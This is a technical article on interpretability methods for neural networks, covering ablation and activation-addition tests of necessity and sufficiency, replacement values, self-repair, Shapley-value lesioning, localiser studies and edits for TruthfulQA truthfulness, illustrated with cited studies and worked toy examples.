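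Testing a range of strengths is more informative than testing one. As the researcher adds more to $a$, with $b$ at 0, the OR circuit's output rises immediately and levels off at 1, whereas the AND circuit's output stays at 0 until the addition exceeds 1 and then rises. A threshold in a real network could have other causes, but if the behaviour appears only when the signal exceeds its natural range, the vector may be replacing something else that the network normally requires.

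### AND, OR and sums in a real network

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such circuits in GPT-2 small. In one task, the model should complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for the important connections between components twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER (a gate whose inputs sum) if both did.

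To check the labels, they removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output changed. Removing a second connection made little further difference for AND connections, as expected if the first removal had already disabled the gate, but a large difference for ADDER connections. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this is weaker support for the label because the team had chosen those connections partly because noising missed them.

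The inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from components that do the same job, while the inputs to an AND gate typically came from components with different jobs. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, also behaves like an OR gate. Ablating components in pairs would expose many OR gates, but the 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and some functions may have more than one backup.

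ADDER gates contributed more to the output than AND or OR gates did, which makes "necessary" and "sufficient" awkward terms because they suit all-or-nothing effects. If the output is simply $a + b$, ablating $a$ lowers the clean output from 2 to 1, and restoring $a$ raises the corrupted output from 0 to 1. If success means an output of at least 1, $a$ is sufficient but not necessary, as in an OR circuit. If success means an output of 2, $a$ is necessary but not sufficient, as in an AND circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory work for a similar reason. An all-or-nothing score such as accuracy can hide real contributors, or attribute the whole effect to whichever one happened to push the model over the threshold.

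Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a general version of this for an idealised model that adds up its components' contributions and decides by the sign of the total. Patching a component from one input into another changes the total by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, while ablating it changes the total by its contribution on one input. Neither change limits the size of the other.

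Suppose, as in that proof, that two heads each contribute −0.5 on a casual text and +1 on a formal one, and that the model writes formally when the total is above zero. The casual text scores −1 and the formal text scores 2. Copying one head's output from the formal run into the casual run raises the casual total to 0.5, so either head is sufficient to make the model formal. Ablating one head leaves the casual total at −0.5 and the formal total at 1, so neither head is necessary on either text. Self-repair would look the same, but here nothing else in the model has changed in response to the ablation.

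### Producing a signal and reading it

A component's position along a path also affects whether it looks sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and with corrupted prompts made of random words. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the score for "Prize".

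Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the starting vectors of both words are all necessary, while denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient. Restoring the head's output brings "Nobel" back, but the word at the next position is still random, so the neuron lacks one of the two inputs it needs. Restoring the neuron works because its value comes from a clean run, in which the head had already copied "Nobel" and "Peace" was in place. The neuron's sufficiency therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is localised there, because the restored value depends on the head's output.

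In any network, a component's value from a clean run reflects clean versions of everything before it, so late sites tend to look sufficient. In the extreme case, copying the whole activation after the last layer at the final position reproduces the clean prediction exactly, whatever the behaviour is. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising identifies a *cross-section* of the circuit, a set of places that together pass on everything the output needs. In the Nobel example, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough, because the head then processes the restored input as usual. But to preserve the behaviour while noising everything outside the circuit, the researcher must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron intact.

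Activation addition replaces the computation that would normally set a neuron's value. Denoising at least uses a value that the model computed from "Nobel Peace". If a researcher runs the model on "purple Tuesday" and raises the neuron's activity herself, the model will answer "Prize" even though the prompt contains neither "Nobel" nor "Peace". She could also bypass the neuron by adding, after the last layer, the direction that the model uses to score the token "Prize". If she added enough of it, the model would answer "Prize" after any prompt. Both experiments show what the later parts of the network do with a signal, but not where the network computes it, or whether it ever does.

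Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, likewise distinguish between controlling a behaviour with a steering vector and finding a variable that the model itself uses to produce it. Zhao's remedy is to look for evidence both that earlier components produce the signal and that the signal then drives later ones.

Ablation doesn't show where the network computes a signal either. The head in the Nobel circuit is necessary, but it only copies a word from one position to the next. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest narrower corruptions, which give more detail. On "purple Peace", restoring the head's output alone brings back "Prize", because "Peace" is already in the prompt. On "Nobel Tuesday", restoring it does nothing, because the head was already copying "Nobel". Together these results show that the head supplies information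 about the first word but not the second.

### The conditions on each conclusion

A successful addition supports the claim that a vector is sufficient *in the context and at the strength tested*. A successful ablation supports the claim that a component is necessary *on the inputs tested and with the replacement value used*.

The replacement value can change the result. In the AND circuit, setting $a$ to 0 on a clean prompt gives an output of 0. If $a$ is 1 on nine-tenths of the inputs used to compute its average, mean ablation sets it to 0.9, and the output is 0.9. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also mentions *optimal ablation*, which replaces an activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss. If $a$ is 1 on every test input and the correct output is 1, that constant will be 1, and $a$ will look unnecessary. Unlike zero ablation, which tests whether the circuit needs the signal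 at all, optimal ablation tests whether the signal needs to vary between inputs.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examined neurons selected from BERT, an older language model, that help a simple classifier tell machine-written text from human text. The study replaced the activity of those neurons with its average. For five of the six text generators tested, the classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, which was within the noise of the result for random neurons. For the sixth, it fell by about one point. But a second test, which patched in realistic activations instead of averages, indicated that the neurons were partly necessary.

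Khemais's distinction may explain why. If many neurons carry overlapping information, replacing the activations of some with an average only removes their contribution, and the others can still determine the output. Copying in values from the opposite kind of text would be a bigger change, because those neurons would then contribute to the opposite output.

Researchers can also use ablation to test sufficiency and addition to test necessity. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model begins a protein sequence, zero-ablated every component outside a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit could reproduce the behaviour alone. This is equivalent to setting every component to zero and restoring only the circuit. Similarly, researchers can add the negative of a steering vector to a run that already shows the behaviour to see whether the behaviour stops.

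### Average effects and single inputs

Suppose a researcher ablates the head in layer 12 on 100 prompts that ask for a formal letter, and 80 of the replies are formal both before and after the ablation. The unchanged total doesn't show that the model doesn't need the head, because 15 replies may have turned from formal to casual while 15 others turned from casual to formal. In that case, the head was necessary for formality on 15 of the prompts.

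Joshi and colleagues argue that necessity is a claim about individual cases like these. They use Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which separates three kinds of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that an outcome would have been different on the same occasion if something had been changed. Claims of the last kind are *counterfactual*. A typical patching experiment shows that intervening on a set of components $S$ changes the average output:

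$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h_S := \tilde{h}_S),\, x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(h_S := \tilde{h}_S)$ means that the researcher sets the activations of $S$ to new values, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts. The claim that $S$ was necessary for the output on one prompt $x_0$ is different:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0).$$

The claim is that setting $S$ to zero would have changed the output on that prompt. An average effect doesn't establish this for any given prompt, and in the letters example the claim is true of particular prompts even though the average effect is zero. Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. They judged that roughly half used wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence, though they describe these as possible gaps rather than errors.

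The difficulty is less severe for neural networks than for most subjects of causal research, because a researcher can repeat the run on $x_0$ with $S$ ablated. If she also fixes any random choice of tokens, the second run gives $y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0)$ directly. Reporting results for each prompt therefore removes much of the difficulty.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) does this for models that process both images and text. For each example, the researchers recorded whether replacing certain concept-related components disrupted the original answer, and whether restoring them recovered a correct one. They reported the share of examples that passed each test and the share that passed both. The joint share matters because it can't be calculated from the other two. If 60% of examples pass each test, anywhere from 20% to 60% could pass both.

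Even if a researcher runs the same prompt twice, the phrase "without $S$" remains somewhat ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed. For example, an OR circuit might have a backup, $b$, that stays at 0 while $a$ is active and rises to 1 when $a$ fails. If the researcher ablates $a$ and lets the rest of the network respond, $b$ rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. If she ablates $a$ and holds $b$ at its original value of 0, the output falls to 0. Both runs show what would have happened without $a$, but $a$ appears necessary only in the second.

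## How can an ablation mislead?

Because of the backup in the last OR circuit, ablating a component that mattered left the output unchanged, which is a *false negative*. An ablation can also produce a *false positive*, where the behaviour fails although the component never implemented it. False positives mostly come from the value that replaces the component's output, or from ablating something that every behaviour needs.

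### What to put in the component's place

During training, later layers adapt to the values that earlier components normally output, and zero may not be among them. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom zero, so zeroing a unit can put the network into a state that ordinary inputs never produce. If performance then drops, the researcher can't tell whether the cause was the loss of the unit's information or the disruptive effect of the zero itself.

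This example uses two invented heads. Head A outputs 5 on every prompt, and the later layers write gibberish if they receive anything else from it. Head B outputs 6 on formal prompts and 4 on casual ones. The later layers write a formal reply when they receive 6 from B, a casual one when they receive 4, and gibberish otherwise. A researcher tries each kind of ablation on 50 formal and 50 casual prompts and counts the replies in the right register.

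| Replacement value | Correct replies, head A ablated | Correct replies, head B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| The head's average output | 100 | 0 |
| Its output on a random prompt | 100 | about 50 |
| Its output on a prompt of the other register | 100 | 0 |
| The best constant | 100 | 50 |

Zero ablation gives the same result for both heads, although only B carries information about formality. Mean ablation gives different results, but it overstates the damage from losing B's information. It replaces B's output, which is normally 6 or 4, with the average, 5. B never outputs 5 on its own, so the model garbles even the replies it could have got right by always writing in one register.

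Resample ablation avoids this because it uses a value the head has really produced, but the result still depends on the donor prompt. A random donor makes B's output uninformative, so half the replies are right by luck, while a donor of the opposite register makes B's output wrong, so none are right. The donor value can also be unnatural in combination with the other heads' outputs, for instance if B now signals "casual" while six other heads signal "formal".

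Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, searches for the constant with the lowest loss:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(a, x)\big],$$

where $L(a, x)$ is the model's loss on input $x$ when the component outputs $a$ regardless of the input. Zero and the mean are both constants, so on the inputs used for the search, optimal ablation can never do more damage than either. Whatever damage remains is damage that no constant could have prevented. For head B the best constant is 4 or 6, and 50 replies survive.

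Unbalanced inputs can make B look almost irrelevant, as they did with the signal in the AND circuit. With 90 formal prompts and 10 casual ones, fixing B at 6 leaves 90 replies correct. Searching for the best constant also takes more compute than using zero, since the researcher has to repeat the search for each component or set of components. The chosen constant may not be a value B would naturally take, because the search selects only for low loss.

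### Outlier units and the "language network"

Zeroing some units does far more damage than zeroing others. Hanna and colleagues cite work showing that a few outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than those of other neurons in the same layer, and that storing these values less precisely severely degrades the model's performance. If a supposed "formality set" includes one of these neurons, ablating the set will ruin most of the model's outputs, including formal letters.

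This possibility is central to a dispute about language. Neuroscientists locate the human *language network* with a *localiser*, a contrast between two conditions. They look for regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) used the same contrast to choose units in language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda et al., 2025) reports that ablating the chosen units impaired language performance more than ablating the same number of other units. The chosen units also predicted recordings from human brains better than random units did.

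Hanna and colleagues think AlKhamissi's team made a flawed inference when it concluded that it had found a language network. The team chose units by differences in activation and then zeroed them. Hanna and colleagues say this method will tend to select outliers because their activations are so large. If so, the ablation may have zeroed a few units that everything depends on. Comparing with an equal number of random units doesn't rule this out, because a random 1% of units has only a 1% chance of including any particular outlier.

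The way units are selected weakens the objection about size. Kryvosheieva and colleagues followed the same selection procedure, which ranks units by a *t*-statistic. This statistic divides the difference between the two conditions by a measure of how much the unit varies, so multiplying a unit's activations by 20 leaves it unchanged. An outlier can still make the list, but only if it separates sentences from non-words fairly consistently.

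Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked the units they had chosen by contrasting grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. They took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and looked for the most responsive units in two separate halves of the data. If outliers were selected regardless of the contrast, the same units should have appeared in both halves. The overlap was 1.03%, about what chance would give, compared with 63–95% for the real contrasts. This is decent evidence that outliers don't dominate the selection, but some could still be among the units picked by a real contrast.

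Their ablations covered 67 syntactic phenomena in seven models. They chose the top 1% of units using half of the sentence pairs, zeroed them, and tested on the other half whether the model still preferred the grammatical sentence. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for random units. Mean ablation also lowered accuracy more for the chosen units than for random ones. But the drop from zeroing varied a lot between models, with 20.91% in Gemma, 12.72% in Mistral and only 0.76% in DeepSeek. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be about 3.9%.

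Localisers for other abilities have done worse. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. They contrasted 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs to find units for *theory of mind* (reasoning about what other people believe), and hard sums with easy ones to find units for mathematics. They then zeroed the 1% of units that responded most, the 1% that responded least, or a random 1% (drawn 15 times per model).

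Removing the most responsive units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, removing the *least* responsive units did significantly more damage than removing either of the other sets of units. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units chosen by the mathematics localiser did more damage than removing those chosen by the theory-of-mind localiser.

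These results show why the controls matter. If the team had only compared the ablated models with intact ones, any drop in theory-of-mind performance after removing "theory-of-mind units" would have looked like a successful localisation. The results don't refute the language network, since the team didn't test the language localiser, and twenty short stories are not much data for locating any function.

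### Selective deficits and double dissociations

If the ablated model still writes fluent casual letters, the researcher can discount most kinds of general damage. This pattern, where one ability fails and another survives, is called a *single dissociation*.

An ablation that harms one task more than another may only show that the first task is harder. Suppose formal letters are harder for the model, so that any mild damage lowers its score by 40 points on formal letters and 5 on casual ones. Ablating almost any part of the model would then seem to cause a selective loss of formality. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes the same weakness in stroke studies, where a single dissociation can't show whether a specific process has failed or the damage is more general.

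A *double dissociation* adds a second ablation with the opposite effect. For example, ablating head A ruins formal letters but spares casual ones, and ablating head B does the reverse. If formal letters were just more fragile, ablating head B should have hurt them too. An outlier unit can't easily explain the pattern either, because ablating a unit that every task needs should hurt both kinds of letter.

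Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern on a much larger scale. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning). Each task had pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every MLP neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the output to that neuron. This product estimates how much the answer would change if they replaced the neuron's value on one problem with its value on the other. A neuron whose activation changes a lot therefore still scores low if the output is insensitive to it.

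They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their values with those from the alternative problem, and tested the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5% when they were in different domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop in other domains |
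|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The dissociation runs in both directions. Language neurons barely affect reasoning, and reasoning neurons affect reasoning far more than language, so neither general damage nor task difficulty explains the results well. These results are also much stronger than the localiser results, perhaps because Han and colleagues selected neurons for their estimated effect on the answer. However, they localised a set of neurons rather than a region, since the neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same mid-to-late layers, though language neurons also appear in early layers.

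Hanna and colleagues had reached a more mixed conclusion with smaller models (2 to 8 billion parameters). For each of ten tasks, they looked for the *circuit*, the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when everything outside it receives activations from a corrupted prompt. If the models had a single language network, circuits for grammar and word meaning should have shared many connections. But the median overlap between two language circuits was 0.15 (where 1 means identical), hardly more than the 0.11 between a language circuit and a reasoning or knowledge circuit. When the team measured how well one task's circuit could perform another task, however, the language tasks clustered together.

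Both teams find some division between language and other abilities when they measure effects on performance, but they disagree about whether language tasks share parts of the network. Their choice of tasks may explain some of this disagreement. Five of the eight language tasks that Han and colleagues used test grammatical agreement, as in "the keys are". Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share many more units with each other than with other kinds of syntax. A set of language tasks that mostly test agreement will therefore make language look more unified than it is.

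Even a clean double dissociation doesn't prove that a part performs the function its lesion disrupts. Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games it could still start up. Some transistors were essential to particular games. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) recount in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* that Jonas and Kording called this picture grossly misleading, because no transistor is specific to a game. Each performs some simple operation that one game needs at start-up and another doesn't. Ablating a head that only relays the formality signal could produce an equally selective deficit.

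### How self-repair hides a component

False negatives are harder to notice, because a null result rarely prompts anyone to look further. Plain redundancy, as in the OR circuit, is the simplest cause. Another is *self-repair*, in which the ablation changes the input to later components and they compensate.

Suppose a head in layer 12 normally adds 2.0 to the logit for "Dear".

1. The researcher ablates the head, so its 2.0 disappears from the residual stream.
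2. Components in later layers read the altered stream and compute different outputs from the ones they would have computed.
3. Together, the new outputs add 1.4 to the logit for "Dear", which is 70% of what was lost.
4. The logit at the end of the network is only 0.6 lower than before.

In general, if the head contributes $d$ directly and later components restore a fraction $r$ of it, the ablation shows

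$$\text{measured effect} = (1 - r)\,d = (1 - 0.7) \times 2.0 = 0.6.$$

If ablating a head has a measured effect of 0.6, the researcher can't tell from that number alone whether the head contributes 0.6 with no repair or 6.0 with 90% repair by other components.

The 70% figure comes from McGrath and colleagues, who described this behaviour in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda, who report the figure, are not very concerned about it, because the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible. That is reasonable for finding candidates, but ranking them is less reliable because a heavily repaired head can fall below a weaker one that is not repaired.

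Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect in ordinary text, using a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. For each head, they subtracted the fall in the final logit from the fall in the head's direct contribution and counted the difference as self-repair, which would be 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 in the example above. They averaged over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest, to measure repair of its real role rather than noise. Many heads in the later layers showed incomplete self-repair, as did heads in models of other sizes and families. Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation throughout, so a natural replacement value doesn't remove the problem.

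Researchers know some of the mechanisms behind self-repair in the task where GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Heads called *name movers* attend to "Mary" and raise its score. *Backup* heads attend to the name less while the name movers are working, and more when they are ablated. But McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced 39% of the self-repair in this task to two heads that lower the score of a name that earlier heads already favour. Without the name movers, these two heads have less to suppress and lower the score less, which makes up for part of the lost signal even though neither head holds a spare copy of the answer.

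The network's rescaling of the residual stream can also help make an ablation misleading. Removing a head's output can shorten the residual stream vector, and dividing by that smaller length makes everything left in the vector larger.

Whether 0.6 is an error therefore depends on what the ablation is meant to measure. The figure is correct as a measure of how much the model's output depends on having the head, which is hardly required. But researchers who use ablation to look for carriers usually want to know how much of the signal the head supplies in an intact model, and for that 0.6 is wrong by a factor of more than three.

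### Joint ablation and freezing

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single test can miss in the same task. In the intact model, the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John" by 2.57. Ablating all three main name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together caused 1.9 times the sum of the damage from ablating each group separately.

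Gong and colleagues avoid searching through thousands of pairs of heads by starting from a set of already identified components. They ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known set removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the "Dear" example, ablating a backup head has no effect in the intact model but an effect of 1.4 once the main head is removed. Ablating an irrelevant head has no effect either time. The team proves that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup head from an irrelevant one.

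Their ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. Removing more heads together might make others look like backups simply because it does more damage, so they repeated the procedure after removing other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for how much they disturbed the output. The figure fell to 40%, which is no better than guessing. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. The scores agreed in direction with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The method also doesn't help someone who has missed the main components as well as the backups.

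Another remedy is *freezing*, or holding later components, such as the backup $b$ in the OR circuit, at their outputs from the intact run. In the "Dear" example, freezing everything that would have compensated shows the full effect of 2.0. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight known backups, the margin fell by 0.57 more than in the ordinary ablation, which made the total loss about three times as large.

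But freezing also blocks legitimate effects. Many heads influence the output through later ones, as the head that copied "Nobel" did, and will appear to do nothing if the researcher freezes all later components. She therefore has to decide which responses count as repair and which are part of how the head normally works. Freezing also combines an ablated early layer with later outputs computed from an intact one, a combination that may never occur with any real input.

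### Lesioning in every combination

A more thorough approach is to ablate many different combinations of components and average the results. The *Shapley value*, borrowed from game theory, does this by imagining that the components join the network one at a time. Let $v(S)$ be the network's performance when only the components in $S$ are intact. For $n$ components, Zavaglia and colleagues give the value of component $i$ as

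$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over every possible order $R$ and $S_i(R)$ is the set of components that join before $i$.

In the "Dear" example, the two components can be added in only two orders. The logit gets 2.0 with the main head present, whether or not the backup is there, 1.4 with only the backup, and 0 with neither. The main head adds 2.0 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins after the backup, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.3. The backup adds 1.4 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its value is 0.7. The two values sum to the full 2.0, whereas ablating the components one at a time would give 0.6 and 0.

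Fakhar and Hilgetag compared the two approaches on a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network plays poorly, scoring 337 on average, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. But it is small enough that they could lesion every neuron and every connection, first one at a time and then in a large sample of combinations.

Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, yet ablating it by itself made almost no difference. Cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, but removing the neuron with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no damage.

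This happens because the loop inhibits neuron 0, which stands for the action "do nothing", while an input neuron labelled −4 excites it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player stands still while aliens shoot at it. If the researchers also cut the connection from −4, nothing excites neuron 0 and the score recovers. This resembles the *Sprague effect* in neuroscience, in which a second brain lesion partly restores vision that an earlier one impaired. Lesioning one part at a time, as in an ordinary double dissociation, cannot reveal this kind of interaction.

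Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations among the neurons' activity. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, so this seemingly independent check would have wrongly increased confidence in the single-lesion ranking. The changes in correlation had no such relationship with the Shapley values.

The main obstacle to using Shapley values on a language model is the amount of computation they require. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have $2^{144}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, so researchers have to sample. Zavaglia and colleagues consider sampling suitable for networks of up to about 100 elements. Grouping heads would reduce the number of combinations but give a coarser answer.

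The average also includes conditions in which most of the network is missing, and a language model with half its heads removed may produce only noise. A component's contribution in those conditions is weak evidence of what it does in the intact model, and the problems with replacement values arise for every component replaced. A high Shapley value also doesn't show that a component is a carrier. The loop on neuron 0 has a high value because it keeps the neuron quiet, which became clear only from a close look at the wiring and the recorded activity.

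## Can the same behaviour be induced from other sites or directions?

Like ablation, addition can make a component look responsible for a behaviour it doesn't implement. Suppose a researcher adds a vector at layer 12, the model writes formally, and she credits layer 12. A vector at layer 5 or at an unrelated head might have worked just as well. The strength of her evidence depends on how often adding a vector at a site that doesn't implement the behaviour would still induce it. The likelihood ratio of 30 for a successful induction assumed a rate of 2%, which was a guess.

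Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, measured such a rate for truthfulness. It was about 21%, though for a more powerful kind of edit than an ordinary steering vector.

### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

Wang and Veitch began by repeating Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers). They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question comes with about three true answers and four false ones.

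The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on questions followed by a true or a false answer, and record the output of every head.
2. For each head, train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's 128 output numbers whether the answer was true.
3. Keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. At each of these heads, add the difference between the average outputs for true and false answers, scaled by how much the head's output normally varies in that direction and by a chosen strength.

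Two judge models then rated the new answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score was the product of the two. (A model that replied "I have no comment" to everything would be truthful but useless.)

The vectors worked at the 16 probed heads. To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Wang and Veitch computed vectors in the same way for 16 random sets of 16 heads and tried a range of strengths. The probed heads scored far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random sets often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This comparison, which many steering papers omit, looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is localised in those 16 heads.

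### Fitting the edit to the outcome

As Wang and Veitch point out, the comparison is flawed because each head's probe and steering vector come from the same activations. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its mean-difference vector will be mostly noise. Adding this vector will do little, even if a better one at the same head would have worked, so the random heads may have failed because of their vectors.

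A fairer comparison would use the best possible edit at each site. To search for it, Wang and Veitch used IPO, a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each pair consisted of a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$, and they had 6,560 pairs for training. Write $\pi_0$ for the probability that the original model gives an answer and $\pi_\phi$ for the probability after the edit. Training minimises

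$$\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+|x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-|x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2 .$$

The first two terms measure how far the edit has shifted the balance from the false answer to the true one, and the last term is the target for that shift. With $\tau = 0.5$ the target is 1, so the odds of the true answer over the false one should rise by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, so minimising the loss doesn't favour a larger shift that would disturb the rest of the model.

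The edit itself is a small change to the matrices through which heads write to the residual stream. For a chosen set of heads $S$ in one layer, it changes the stream $h$ to

$$h + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_{i \in S} W_i b_i .$$

Here $b_i$ is a vector added at head $i$, and $W_i$ is the matrix that maps that head's output into the residual stream. The list $o$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and its dot product with $a$ sets the strength. Training finds both $a$ and the $b_i$. Activation addition has the same form, except that its strength is a constant.

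Wang and Veitch first fitted this edit across every head in the model as a benchmark. The edited model scored almost perfectly on truthfulness and informativeness combined, far better than it had with the mean-difference vectors.

### Random heads do as well

When they confined the fitted edit to the 16 probed heads, it did about as well as the edit to the whole model. However, edits fitted at the same random sets of heads that had failed with mean-difference vectors were often just as effective. Without that comparison, the success at the probed heads would have been even stronger evidence for localisation there than the original result.

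Editing sixteen heads might be enough to make a model do almost anything, so Wang and Veitch also fitted edits to single heads, choosing 24 at random. Five of the 24 edits worked as well as the edit to the whole model, but no probe at those five heads was accurate.

Putting this rate into the earlier calculation gives

$$\frac{0.6}{5/24} = \frac{0.6}{0.21} \approx 3,$$

which is about the same as the ratio of 2 for an ablation with no control for general damage.

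| Chance of success at a carrier | Chance of success elsewhere | Ratio | A 5% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 (guess) | 30 | 61% |
| 0.6 | 0.21 (measured, fitted edits) | 2.9 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 0.21 (measured, fitted edits) | 4.8 | 20% |

The last row is included because the 0.6 allowed for failures caused by badly chosen vectors, which fitting should make rarer. Even if a fitted edit always succeeded at a carrier, the ratio would stay below 5. It would be lower still for sets of 16 heads, where it can't exceed 2 if only half of the random sets match the probed ones.

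With only 24 heads sampled, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 9% to 40%. The 21% is also based on each head's best score, so the rate for a single attempt may be lower. And some of the five heads could be carriers that the probes missed, which shouldn't count as false positives. But the rate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to restore the original ratio.

### Is a fitted edit a fair test?

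Someone who thinks the function is localised in the 16 heads could reply that the fitted edit is a different kind of intervention from the one that made those heads look special.

The edit is only partly local, because it changes only the chosen head's output but its strength $\langle a, o\rangle$ depends on every head in the layer. Suppose head A outputs 1 when the model is about to repeat a misconception and 0 otherwise, while head B outputs 3 on every input. If a researcher fits an edit at head B, training can set the strength to twice A's output and ignore B's. The edit then adds a correction through B exactly when A outputs 1, and it works well even though B carries no information about truth. In a single-head edit to Alpaca-7B, training sets 4,224 numbers, and 3,968 of them weight the outputs of the other 31 heads in the layer.

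Wang and Veitch mention that a constant strength could replace the variable one, but they preferred the variable one because it comes closer to the best possible edit at a site. That choice makes sense for studying what someone could achieve by writing to a head, but it makes the result harder to interpret as a fact about the head. Fitting a constant vector at the same 24 heads would show how much of the success depended on reading from the other heads.

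The second part of the reply is that training selects the edit for its effect on the output. A mean-difference vector comes from the model's own activity, and the researcher tunes only its strength. It will work only if the site's activity distinguishes true from false answers and later layers respond to that difference. These are most of the requirements for being a carrier. A trained edit can work even if the site's activity doesn't distinguish true from false answers. Its success at another site doesn't show that the original site wasn't involved, but it also isn't evidence about what the other site did before the edit.

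Training can also meet its objective through a shortcut. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested edits meant to correct faulty reasoning on types of problem the model could already solve. The edits had often only pushed the model towards one answer label on every problem. Evasive answers are the most obvious shortcut on TruthfulQA, so Wang and Veitch also score informativeness to guard against them.

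Critics reply that the mean-difference comparison is close to circular. Suppose a probed head's output differs by 2.0 between true and false answers, and a random head's by only 0.02. Chance variation in the sample will then determine the direction of the random head's vector. If adding that vector fails, the researcher learns only that the head's activity barely distinguishes true from false, which she already knew from the probe. If adding a vector at the probed heads succeeds, she does learn that later layers respond to the difference there. But she still doesn't know whether they would respond less to an equally good vector somewhere else.

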